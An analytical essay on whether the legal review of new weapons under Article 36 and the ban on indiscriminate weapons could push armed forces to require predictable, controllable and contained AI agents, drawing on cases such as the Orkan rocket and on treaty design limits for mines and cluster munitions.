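# Could the legal review of weapons make states demand controllable, scope-limited AI agents?

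## What a weapons review is, and the argument built on it

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether it would break international law. Most states have a treaty duty to carry out these reviews. The question is whether this duty could lead armed forces to demand AI systems that people can predict, confine and stop, and whether that demand could then fund or steer research on making AI systems do what people intend.

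International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to which every state belongs. Separate treaties ban particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. But the legal scholar Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most weapons in states' arsenals fall only under general rules, which are abstract and effective only if each state applies them to its own new weapons.

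### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts, sets out the duty to review new weapons. It applies when a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means of warfare or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the way a force uses its weapons and equipment. The protocol itself does not define any of these terms or set a procedure for the review.

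According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, the four stages call for reviews of different depth. Study includes research that a state pays companies or universities to do, and a light review is enough. Development, when engineers build and test prototypes, usually needs a more intensive review. Acquisition means buying from another state or from a firm, and the buyer may not rely on the seller's legal opinion. Adoption is the entry into service, and its review can be short if the earlier ones went well. One reason to start early is financial. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warn that procurement can take years and that a state may end up with a weapon it cannot lawfully use. The early stages are also the most valuable for anyone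 who hopes that the law will shape AI, because a lawyer who first sees a system just before deployment can reject it or restrict its use but can hardly redesign it.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states gave up explosive projectiles under 400 grams, is a forerunner of Article 36. The signatories also reserved the right "to come hereafter to an understanding" whenever someone drew up a precise proposal about future improvements in armament. Buchan finds a review obligation in the declaration, but the text, which Lawand and colleagues reprint, is only an agreement among governments to talk again. It did not require any state to examine its own arsenal. Formal reviews came a century later, when Sweden and the United States both set them up in 1974, three years before the protocol.

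According to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some states wanted an international body to judge new weapons when diplomats were drafting the protocol, but the proposal found little support. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons, and no outside authority checks the result. Goussac and Liivoja also note that government experts who met before the negotiations were already worried about "the automation of the battlefield". Applying the article to machines that act without a soldier therefore does not stray far from what its drafters had in mind.

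### Which states have the duty

The protocol had 174 parties in June 2024, according to the ICRC (2024). Russia and China are among them. Jevglevskaja lists 22 states that are not parties, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Germany and the United Kingdom joined with the reservation that the protocol's new rules do not govern nuclear weapons (Boulanin, 2015, *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*).

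Few parties have shown that they review weapons. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with a review procedure. Boulanin, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2015, put the number of parties with one at 12 to 15. In *Keeping up with conflict* (The Strategist, 2019), Patrick Griffiths put the figure at fewer than 20 countries worldwide, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia-Pacific. Buchan still relies on that worldwide figure in 2026, though Jevglevskaja gives a slightly newer one of at least 20.

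That total needs some caution because it includes Russia, Italy and Finland on the basis of their own statements in diplomatic meetings. It also includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties, so it covers only eighteen of the 174 parties, or roughly one in ten. Detailed accounts are rarer. A SIPRI compendium describes nine national procedures, based on the governments' own answers to a questionnaire. Boulanin suggests that some of the states that do nothing may not know of the duty, some lack money or expertise, and others make no arms and trust the states that sell to them, although Lawand and colleagues tell buyers not to accept that kind of assurance.

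The duty would bind every state if it were part of customary international law, the unwritten law that forms once enough states follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. Buchan cites the protocol's very wide membership and the appearance of a review duty in successive treaties as support, though the second point depends on that generous reading of 1868. But most parties do not seem to do what the supposed custom requires. The conduct of non-parties, which counts for more here because a party may simply be obeying the treaty, also gives little support. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of Department of Defense policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews as the best way to keep its weapons lawful but does not call them a customary duty.

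This evidence only weakly supports the claim that customary international law requires weapons reviews. The United States, whose military budget and AI companies matter most to the argument, has only a policy of reviewing weapons. The policy has lasted since 1974, but a government can rewrite a policy on its own, which it cannot do with a treaty.

An alternative legal basis would close that gap. Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions, known as Common Article 1, commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a short statement from 2021, derives a duty to review weapons from the obligation to ensure respect. Every state belongs to the conventions, so this duty would also bind the United States and Israel. Lawand and colleagues argue similarly. They call it a truism that states may not use unlawful weapons, and conclude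 that a state that takes its obligations seriously must find out whether its new weapons are lawful.

Buchan accepts the inference that a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but calls it "fallacious", a word borrowed from Jevglevskaja, to equate this duty with the one in Article 36. Common Article 1 would require a check shortly before adoption, and only against humanitarian law. Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, which can include human rights and environmental law. The objection could be taken further, because a duty to reach a result normally leaves the means open. A state that never reviews its weapons, but never uses an unlawful one, has arguably breached no duty.

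The difference in timing is what matters for AI, because a late check can change little. American practice partly makes up for this difference. According to Boulanin, US military lawyers carry out a first review before formal development begins and a final one before the first production contract.

### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no method, but reviewers tend to work in much the same order. They first ask whether the duty applies, which depends on whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare and whether it is new. A weapon can be new because the state is buying it for the first time or because someone has modified an old one. Which software the duty covers is disputed. Reviewers then check whether a treaty or customary rule that binds the state specifically bans or restricts this type of weapon. The answer can differ between states, since a party to the 1997 convention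 on anti-personnel mines has given up mines that a non-party may still lay.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewer checks the weapon against the general ones. These forbid weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and weapons that will foreseeably do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. They also forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or because nobody can limit their effects as the law requires. The argument about AI relies mainly on this last ban.

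Where no treaty or customary rule determines whether a weapon is lawful, the ICRC thinks reviewers should consider the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899 and refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan thinks state practice does not support using the clause as a separate test, and the United States denies that it prohibits any particular weapon. If reviewers did use it as a separate test, it could be a strong argument against machines that choose human targets.

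At every step the reviewer judges the weapon's normal or expected use. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which Lawand and colleagues quote, explains that people can use almost any weapon unlawfully, and no state can be expected to analyse every possible abuse. An accurate rifle is still a lawful weapon if a soldier unlawfully turns it on civilians, whereas poison is unlawful in itself.

AI systems fit this division badly. When a system doesn't follow its instructions, nobody has misused it or intended the result. The sensible reading is that expected use includes failures that testers can foresee in ordinary operation, so the reviewer has to consider them. The formula offers little help with failures that nobody can foresee.

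Other rules depend on facts that only a commander will have. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. A reviewer cannot settle in advance whether a particular strike will follow these rules, but can assess whether the weapon makes compliance harder and set conditions in response.

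A review can therefore find a weapon lawful, unlawful, or lawful with conditions on its use. If the weapon is unlawful, Lawand and colleagues argue, the law requires the state to stop developing or buying it. If it is lawful with conditions, the armed force writes those conditions into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would approve it and give commanders a checklist.

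For AI systems in general, Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may find that the state cannot field the system.

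That comes close to a legal demand for controllability. But conditions can also give engineers less reason to improve a weapon. If a force agrees to use a drone only over open sea, the drone can be approved without getting any better. Lawand and colleagues describe a variant that is more useful to someone who wants better systems, in which the reviewer withholds approval until the developer has modified the weapon. American reviewers can do something similar by listing in a disapproval the corrections that might earn a favourable second review.

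The force of a finding varies by country. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, hold that a finding of illegality should override any advice in favour of using the system. The procedures Boulanin described in 2015 gave findings less force. Sweden's independent delegation examined two or three weapons a year and issued non-binding decisions, which the agency concerned could appeal to the government. Germany's steering group made recommendations. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers wrote formal legal advice, which a colleague checked. Most states keep their reviews confidential, and the United States classifies its records, so outsiders cannot tell how often a reviewer has stopped a weapon or forced a change in its design.

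### AI agents and the argument

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a database, a web browser or a radio link. Buchan divides military AI into decision-support and decision-making systems, and a military agent could be either. A decision-support agent might search intelligence files and propose targets, leaving the decision to people. A decision-making agent would act by itself. The best-known example of a decision-making system is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Another is software that attacks computer networks by itself.

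Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw in training. It differs from controllability, which is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct and stop a system. It also differs from containment, which uses outside limits, such as a closed network or a fixed area of operation, to keep a system's effects within bounds whatever the system tries to do. A scope-limited agent is restricted to stated tasks, targets, places, times or networks, and those limits may come from its training, its containment or both. A poorly aligned agent can still be well contained, and a reviewer concerned with a weapon's effects might accept that.

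Some people see in all this an opening for alignment research. If the law already forbids weapons that nobody can control, and already makes states check, then armed forces have a standing reason to finance the predictability and control that AI agents lack. Armed forces have other reasons too. A weapon that ignores orders endangers its owner, and a defence ministry can insist on human control as a matter of policy, so the mere fact that a military pays for control does not show that the law made it pay. The legal argument needs six premises:

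1. The duty binds the states that matter. It binds most of them by treaty; in the case of the United States, domestic policy has to stand in for it.
2. The duty covers AI agents. It would have to reach agents that only advise people as well as those that attack, and the updates that change an agent after its approval.
3. The law forbids uncontrollable effects, in a sense that catches an agent whose users cannot predict or stop it.
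4. Reviews are strict enough to matter. Reviewers must get evidence good enough to judge a learning system, and must be able to make a refusal stick.
5. Militaries respond by buying or funding controllability. They could instead accept tight conditions of approval, choose a simpler machine, or argue that the system needs no review.
6. What they fund helps alignment. Better fences and off-switches would satisfy many reviewers, and might teach researchers little about how to make an agent pursue what people intend.

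## The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited

The claim that the law forbids uncontrollable weapons depends mainly on Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*. It bans indiscriminate attacks and defines three kinds. Point (a) covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, the treaty's term for a lawful target. Point (b) covers attacks with weapons or tactics that cannot be directed at such an objective. Point (c) covers attacks with weapons or tactics "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". Point (a) concerns the attacker's conduct, while (b) and (c) concern what the weapon makes possible.

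The same ban exists in customary law, so it also binds states outside the protocol. In its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, the ICRC set out the three kinds of attack as Rule 12, with "international humanitarian law" in place of "this Protocol", and found that the rule applies in civil wars too. Rule 71, as quoted in *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, prohibits the use of weapons "which are by nature indiscriminate". *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, the ICRC's commentary on Rule 12, reports no official practice to the contrary and lists the United States among the countries whose military manuals contain the definition in whole or in part.

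The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, stated the ban in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The ICJ (1996) held that states must never attack civilians and so must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". It counted the fundamental rules of humanitarian law among the "intransgressible principles of international customary law", which bind every state regardless of which treaties it has ratified. It is therefore more certain that the ban binds the United States and Israel than that the duty to review weapons does. American reviewers apply the ban as law, although the review itself is required only by policy.

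The court's wording is loose, because the person holding a rifle, not the rifle, distinguishes a soldier from a farmer. The rifle is lawful because it strikes roughly where that person aims it. When a machine selects its own targets, people give it part of the task of distinguishing, so the court's wording applies more literally.

Point (c) matters most for AI, but its legal foundation is weaker than that of point (b). The ICRC study traces Rule 71 to point (b) alone. It justifies point (c) by a "logical argument" that weapons should be unlawful if their effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and concedes that this "begs the question as to what those limitations are". A 1980 protocol on mines and its 1996 amendment repeat points (a) and (b) but leave out (c). The ICRC (2014) later partly answered the question, saying that the limits come notably from the ban on disproportionate attacks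 and from rules protecting the environment, and that point (c) also covers weapons whose effects nobody can control in time and space. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) uses both points to define a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. The weaker foundation of point (c) hardly matters for a weapon that would break it in every attack, since nobody could ever lawfully use that weapon. The case for banning a weapon itself is weaker if it would break point (c) only in some attacks.

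### How few weapons are indiscriminate by nature

A mortar crew that fires into a town without choosing a target commits an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon. The fault lies in how the crew used the mortar, so the army can keep it. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only when the fault lies in the weapon itself, and lawyers disagree about how serious that fault must be.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, described an unresolved debate between two readings of the ban. Under one, the test is whether a weapon, as commonly used, strikes civilians and combatants indiscriminately. Under the other, which comes from a 1974 conference of government experts in Lucerne, the test is whether a force can employ the weapon "with sufficient or with predictable accuracy against the chosen target". Higgins concluded that, on either reading, a weapon is unlawful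 in itself if nobody can target it at a military objective only. Collateral civilian deaths do not make a weapon unlawful in itself. She also thought humanitarian law could rule out a whole type of weapon only if no use of it, anywhere, could comply.

The ICRC's 2025 test is stricter than Higgins's. It requires that a force be able to use an autonomous weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A weapon whose only lawful use is in a remote desert would pass Higgins's test, but it would fail the ICRC's if its owner also expected to use it in towns.

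Nuclear weapons show how reluctant judges are to place a weapon in this class. Some states told the ICJ that the effects of nuclear weapons are largely uncontrollable and that no force could confine them to military targets in time or space. The United Kingdom replied with the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas. The court found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements, but could not conclude with certainty that their use would be illegal in every circumstance. *International humanitarian law and the Advisory Opinion of the International Court* (2010), a commentary on the opinion, reports that eight of the fourteen judges considered the use of nuclear weapons illegal and three thought it might be lawful in extreme circumstances. Since a court with that majority still did not declare nuclear weapons unlawful in themselves, it is hard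 to imagine a court doing so for a broad category such as learning drones.

The commentary's short list includes bacteriological weapons, in general poison gas, and arguably anti-personnel mines. It excludes a bullet or missile that simply misses. Separate treaties now prohibit biological and chemical weapons by name, so states have seldom had to rely on the general ban alone. Accusations that a weapon falls under the ban are more common than weapons that do. Stephen Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, notes that outside observers often lack targeting data, so they frequently judge an attack by its effects or assert that the weapon was inherently unlawful.

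### Germs, the V-2 and the Orkan rocket

Biological agents are the clearest case under point (c). An attacker could aim a pathogen at a barracks, which would satisfy point (b), but the ICRC explains that after release its effects escape the attacker's control and may reach both soldiers and civilians. Among machines, the closest parallel is a program that copies itself from one network to the next.

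The V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, fails under point (b). Its effects were limited enough, because its warhead exploded once and did its damage locally. But at a range of about 300 kilometres it could land several kilometres from its aim point, so its crews could hit a city but not a chosen building in it. Even the V-2 might have had a lawful target, such as a very large military training area far from any town. It would then pass Higgins's test but still fail the ICRC's, because Germany built it to bombard cities.

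The most detailed ruling concerns the M-87 Orkan, a Yugoslav rocket. On 2 and 3 May 1995 Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkans at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring 214. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Milan Martić, the political leader who ordered the attacks. The ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision* includes extracts from the trial judges' technical findings. The Orkan is unguided and has a range of up to 50 kilometres. Each rocket carried 288 bomblets, each with 420 steel pellets, for a total of about 121,000 pellets. Each pellet could kill within ten metres. The bomblets left the rocket 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and spread over about two hectares.

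The rocket's error mattered more than the spread of its bomblets. The launchers stood between 47 and 51 kilometres from Zagreb, at the end of the Orkan's range, where the dispersion error is about 1,000 metres in any direction. An expert witness, whose evidence the ICTY (2008) reviewed on appeal, used the rocket's firing tables. At 49 kilometres, they gave a dispersion ellipse with semi-axes of 972 and 1,032 metres. Its area was more than three square kilometres, roughly 150 times the area covered by one rocket's bomblets. The Serb command reported that it had fired at the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. Of these, only the airport was hit, by a single bomblet that landed in a parking lot.

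The defence proposed a much smaller ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The appeals judges replied that nobody had shown how that figure was calculated. Even if it was right, they said, the finding against the Orkan would hardly be unreasonable. They did not say how small the ellipse would have had to be.

The tribunal called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon", but the trial judges relied on the rocket's characteristics together with "the firing range in this specific instance", and the appeals judges upheld the finding "in the circumstances of the case". The rocket's error shrinks at shorter range, and its main military purpose is to hit soldiers and armoured vehicles. Firing it from closer in at an armoured column on an empty plain might break no rule. The most cited example of an indiscriminate weapon is therefore partly an example of indiscriminate use, and a reviewer could have approved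 the Orkan with a maximum range and a ban on firing it at towns.

### What the text asks of a machine that chooses its actions

People who call for "controllable" military AI may mean any of four properties. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in the conditions where it is used. A drone that attacks every six-wheeled lorry it sees is highly predictable, even though it will attack civilian ones. Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do. A ship's gun that destroys 99 of 100 incoming missiles in trials is reliable, but its crew cannot tell from that score whether in the hundredth case the gun will hold its fire or shoot at an airliner.

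The other two are controllability and containment. A drone that its operator can direct, correct and recall by radio is controllable until the enemy jams the link. An armed robot that runs on a rail behind a fence, in a strip the army has cleared of civilians, is well contained even if its software is poor.

Article 51(4) names none of these properties. Point (b) requires that people be able to direct the weapon at a target, which is the first part of controllability. It does not require that they be able to correct or stop it afterwards, since shells are lawful even though no one can call them back. A separate rule requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which gives some support for requiring an off-switch. But armed forces have never interpreted this rule as banning weapons that cannot be recalled.

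Point (c) requires limited effects, and the limits can come from containment or from the weapon's own behaviour, if that is dependable enough. Reliability matters by degree, because nobody can direct a weapon that seldom does what it is meant to do. Predictability matters indirectly, because a reviewer or commander has to know in advance that the limits will hold, but does not have to know what the system will do within them.

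### From unpredictable to unlawful

The ICRC's 2025 paper makes the fullest case that some AI weapons are already illegal. It starts from the undisputed ban and adds that users can direct a weapon or limit its effects only if they can anticipate what it will do. According to the paper, activating a machine without that knowledge would be "tantamount to blind firing".

It is hard to say how well users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, because the law sets no numerical error rate. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal once tried to set one in the trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces fired about 900 shells at the town of Knin in August 1995. They took 200 metres as the permissible margin of error, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, and presumed that shells landing farther than that from a lawful target were unlawful. Gotovina complained on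 appeal that the indictment had given no notice of this presumption, according to the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. In 2012 the appeals judges found no basis in the evidence for the 200-metre figure, rejected it, and acquitted him.

The lack of a number does not defeat the argument, since courts routinely apply standards such as "reasonable". But it allows two competent reviewers to disagree about the same test results, and a government under pressure to choose the more lenient reviewer. It also weakens the ICRC's treatment of swarms, groups of machines whose combined behaviour nobody programmed directly. The ICRC objects that people can know such behaviour only as a probability distribution, but the same is true of artillery, whose firing tables record how shells scatter. A learning system differs in that its users may not know the distribution, or may know it only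 for conditions like those in the tests. A commander can plan around an error that testers have measured, so the rule is better read as a ban on error of unknown size than as a ban on chance.

The next step in the argument, that users of an opaque system cannot anticipate its effects, does not always hold. Testers may establish what a system does across thousands of trials without being able to explain any single result, and Article 51(4) does not require explanations. The ICRC is concerned about machines whose output nobody can "understand, predict or explain", especially those whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. It argues that a user needs to know how sensors and software behave at night, in bad weather or under enemy deception, just as a soldier who fires a laser-guided bomb needs to know how smoke affects lasers. This is a good reason to test under realistic conditions,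 but it does not show that opaque machines are always unpredictable. Machines that keep learning after activation are a harder case, because they may no longer behave as they did in tests.

A force can also limit a system's effects by choosing where and when to use it. Suppose a drone flies at 90 kilometres an hour and its battery lasts 20 minutes. It cannot strike anything more than 30 kilometres from its launch point, whatever its software does. If a navy releases it at sea and knows that no civilian ship or aircraft will come within that range, the reviewer doesn't need to know how the drone picks its targets to be sure that no civilian is at risk. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them and can intervene.

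But the longer a machine operates and the more places it can reach, the less a fence or a battery can limit its effects, and the more its lawfulness depends on its own behaviour. Over a city, the same drone could make mistakes anywhere in a circle of more than 2,800 square kilometres. Since its users do not pick the individual target, the ICRC holds that they must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and time it is active. Activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack.

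The last step, from "nobody can anticipate its effects" to "indiscriminate by nature", holds only if the effects are unforeseeable in the weapon's normal or expected use. States largely decide what that use is. If a navy approves the drone only for open water, that becomes its normal use, and the charge that it is indiscriminate by nature fails. In October 2025 the ICRC wrote that a user's inability to understand, predict or explain a system's output makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC (2026) position paper from March says only that the resulting lack of control "potentially" does so, which fits the cases better. The ICRC also asks for a new treaty to ban such systems expressly, which suggests that it does not want to depend on the existing rule alone.

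The argument succeeds for a narrow group of systems. A weapon fails the ICRC's test if it chooses its own targets, nobody can predict its behaviour within known margins, and its owner intends to use it among civilians without outside limits. It could still pass Higgins's test, because a force might use it lawfully over empty sea, but the owner's intended use would be illegal as an indiscriminate attack. If any of those conditions is missing, a competent government lawyer has a defence.

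Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not prevent deliberate harm, because a predictable system can do exactly the harm its users planned. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), PAX's report on explosive weapons, has a heading for the Orkan that reads "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". The trial judges found that by 2 May those involved knew what the rocket would do to Zagreb, and that after the first day's news coverage nobody could doubt it. Martić ordered a second attack anyway, so better prediction would not have saved anyone. A fully controllable weapon would have let him choose the victims more precisely, and civilians' legal protection would then have depended on the plain ban on attacking them. The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited protects civilians only when the weapon's users have lawful intentions.

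### How much control the rule compels

By itself, the ban requires only that people can direct the system at military targets when they activate it and have good grounds to expect that its effects will stay within lawful bounds. It doesn't require an off-switch, a way to correct the system while it operates, an explanation of its choices, or any particular training method. A force can meet the requirements with a better machine or a smaller area of operation, and the smaller area is usually cheaper.

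Within that minimum, the rule is strict. The ICRC (2020) stresses that the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians is absolute and does not depend on what is feasible. Martić's lawyers pointed out that Serb forces had another rocket system, but the appeals judges held that the availability of another weapon was irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. By the same logic, a force cannot justify using an unpredictable AI system among civilians by arguing that no better one is available. It must keep the system away from civilians or not use it at all.

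The more a state wants its weapons to do on their own, therefore, the more control the rule requires. A navy that wants a missile-defence gun for the open sea needs little from alignment research. An army that wants agents to choose targets for days across a populated region cannot confine them, and would need evidence about how they behave in untested situations. In that case, the legal minimum is close to what alignment research aims for. But the rule gives the army no reason to want such agents, and the army can comply equally well by doing without them.

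## When weapons law made engineers build in limits: mines and cluster munitions

The general ban on indiscriminate weapons lets armed forces choose how to limit a weapon's effects. Four other rules narrowed that choice by setting design requirements for mines and bomblets, mostly so that they would stop being dangerous once nobody controlled them. Each rule included a numerical limit. These rules are probably the closest weapons law has come to requiring containment.

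### Hague Convention VIII: one hour

A drifting mine explodes against whichever ship touches it first, whether warship or ferry. Article 1 of Convention VIII, adopted at the Second Hague Peace Conference in 1907 and reprinted by the US State Department, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The rule for drifting mines limits how long they stay dangerous after human control ends, but not what they do in that time.

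The governments that chose the figure apparently knew that engineers could meet it. Article 6 mentions powers that "do not at present own perfected mines" of the required pattern, which implies that others did. Powers without such mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. For anchored mines, Article 3 sets no figure and requires belligerents only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time.

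The convention has never been seriously tested. Under Article 7, it binds no one in a war unless every belligerent is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, and navies have since acquired mines that react to a passing ship's magnetism or noise. Navies that found the one-hour rule expensive could therefore usually avoid it lawfully, which makes it hard to tell whether the rule changed what they bought or whether the mechanisms worked at sea.

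### Amended Protocol II: 10% after 30 days, one in a thousand after 120

The rule for land mines is far more exact. It appears in Amended Protocol II to the UN convention on conventional weapons, formally the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), and relies on self-destruction and self-deactivation. A self-destruction mechanism blows up the mine after a set time. Self-deactivation disables the mine when a part it needs, such as a battery, is exhausted.

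The protocol's Technical Annex sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines fired from artillery or dropped from aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Self-deactivation is the backup, and with both devices, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

The share of mines still working after 120 days is the share that fails to self-destruct multiplied by the share of those survivors whose battery also fails to run down. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may be intact after a month, but no more than ten may still work after four months. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the limit, the battery can outlast its term in no more than 1% of the survivors. A manufacturer whose self-destruction mechanism fails in only 1% of mines could use a battery that outlasts its term in 10% of those survivors.

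A single fault could in principle defeat both devices, and *q* would then be much higher than a separate test of the battery suggests. The definition of self-deactivation reduces this risk, because a mine whose battery dies early may fail to self-destruct but also can't explode under anyone. To be 95% confident of the one-in-a-thousand figure, a tester would need to see nearly 3,000 mines in a row go dead on time, which is laborious but feasible for a cheap object made by the thousand.

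Again, diplomats set these numbers to fit existing technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* notes that self-destructing and self-deactivating features developed alongside mines scattered by aircraft and artillery. American forces had such mines in the 1991 Gulf War. An army has its own reasons to want them, since it may need to cross ground it has mined. Other states were further behind. In January 1995 a British minister told parliament that the armed forces had no self-destructing anti-personnel mines and that the ministry had never tested the failure rates of such mines (Hansard, 1995).

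It is unclear whether the mines perform in war as the annex requires. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2002 that the effect of American self-destructing mines in the Gulf War was unknown. POGO, a watchdog group, says in a summary that the auditors found more duds among the mines than expected. The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had confused mines with unexploded bomblets and so made the mines look worse than they were.

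States that found the rule burdensome had two ways to soften it. The annex let them defer compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already made, and Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Belarus invoked this clause in 2004. Article 5 also permits hand-laid mines without either device if soldiers mark, guard and fence the area and clear it before they leave. Soldiers cannot fence a minefield as they scatter it by rocket, so the devices are compulsory for scattered anti-personnel mines. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires them only "to the extent feasible" and gives no failure rate.

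Many states soon went further and joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel mines even if they self-destruct. The ban ended the market for self-destructing anti-personnel mines in those states. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They may now buy anti-personnel mines again, but all five are still bound by the technical rules in Amended Protocol II. Any mines they scatter must meet the 1996 figures, and any they lay by hand must either meet those figures or be kept inside a fenced and guarded area.

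### The Convention on Cluster Munitions: fewer than ten

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, and the duds can kill people for decades. The Israeli M85 bomblet showed that setting a maximum failure rate might do little to solve this. The M85 has a self-destruct feature, and its manufacturer advertised a "hazardous dud" rate below 0.1%. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers from Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10% had failed to explode, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The two figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, though they are not strictly comparable because the manufacturer counted only the duds it considered hazardous.

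The governments that agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008 left out failure rates altogether. Article 2 instead exempts a munition from the ban if it has five features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

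A munition needs all five. An inspector can check most of them by taking one shell apart, without test-firing shells or surveying a battlefield.

The German SMArt 155 and Swedish BONUS artillery shells pass the convention's test, according to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster*. Each releases two submunitions that use their own sensors to search for a vehicle. Both shells predate the convention, so its drafters were describing weapons that manufacturers already sold. Germany and Sweden could join the convention and keep making them.

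The convention sets no reliability standard for the exempt submunitions. Some field evidence comes from a similar American bomb, the CBU-105, which fails the convention's first condition because it carries ten sensor-fuzed submunitions. The Pentagon maintained that no more than 1% would be left unexploded. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that Human Rights Watch investigators found submunitions that had not separated or had not exploded in at least three attacks in Yemen, and that they judged the failure rate to be above 1%.

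Compliance reduces a shell's firepower and raises its price. An older American shell holds 72 or 88 bomblets, while a BONUS shell holds two. The US Army paid $71 million for 1,250 BONUS shells in 2018, or about $57,000 each.

Parties to the convention have nevertheless kept to it. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists 112 parties and reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. The states that used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026 (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) had never joined. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first party to leave, citing the threat from Russia. It could have stayed and still bought sensor-fuzed shells under the exemption.

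### The American 1%

The United States stayed outside the convention and set its own limit on failure rates. In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 must work at least 99% of the time. A later defense secretary, Robert Gates, went further on 19 June 2008, three weeks after negotiators had agreed the convention. He barred American forces from using, from 2019, cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) says this requirement could not be waived. The timing suggests that the Pentagon was responding to the treaty, and a State Department official had said in May 2008 that the United States preferred "technological fixes" to a ban.

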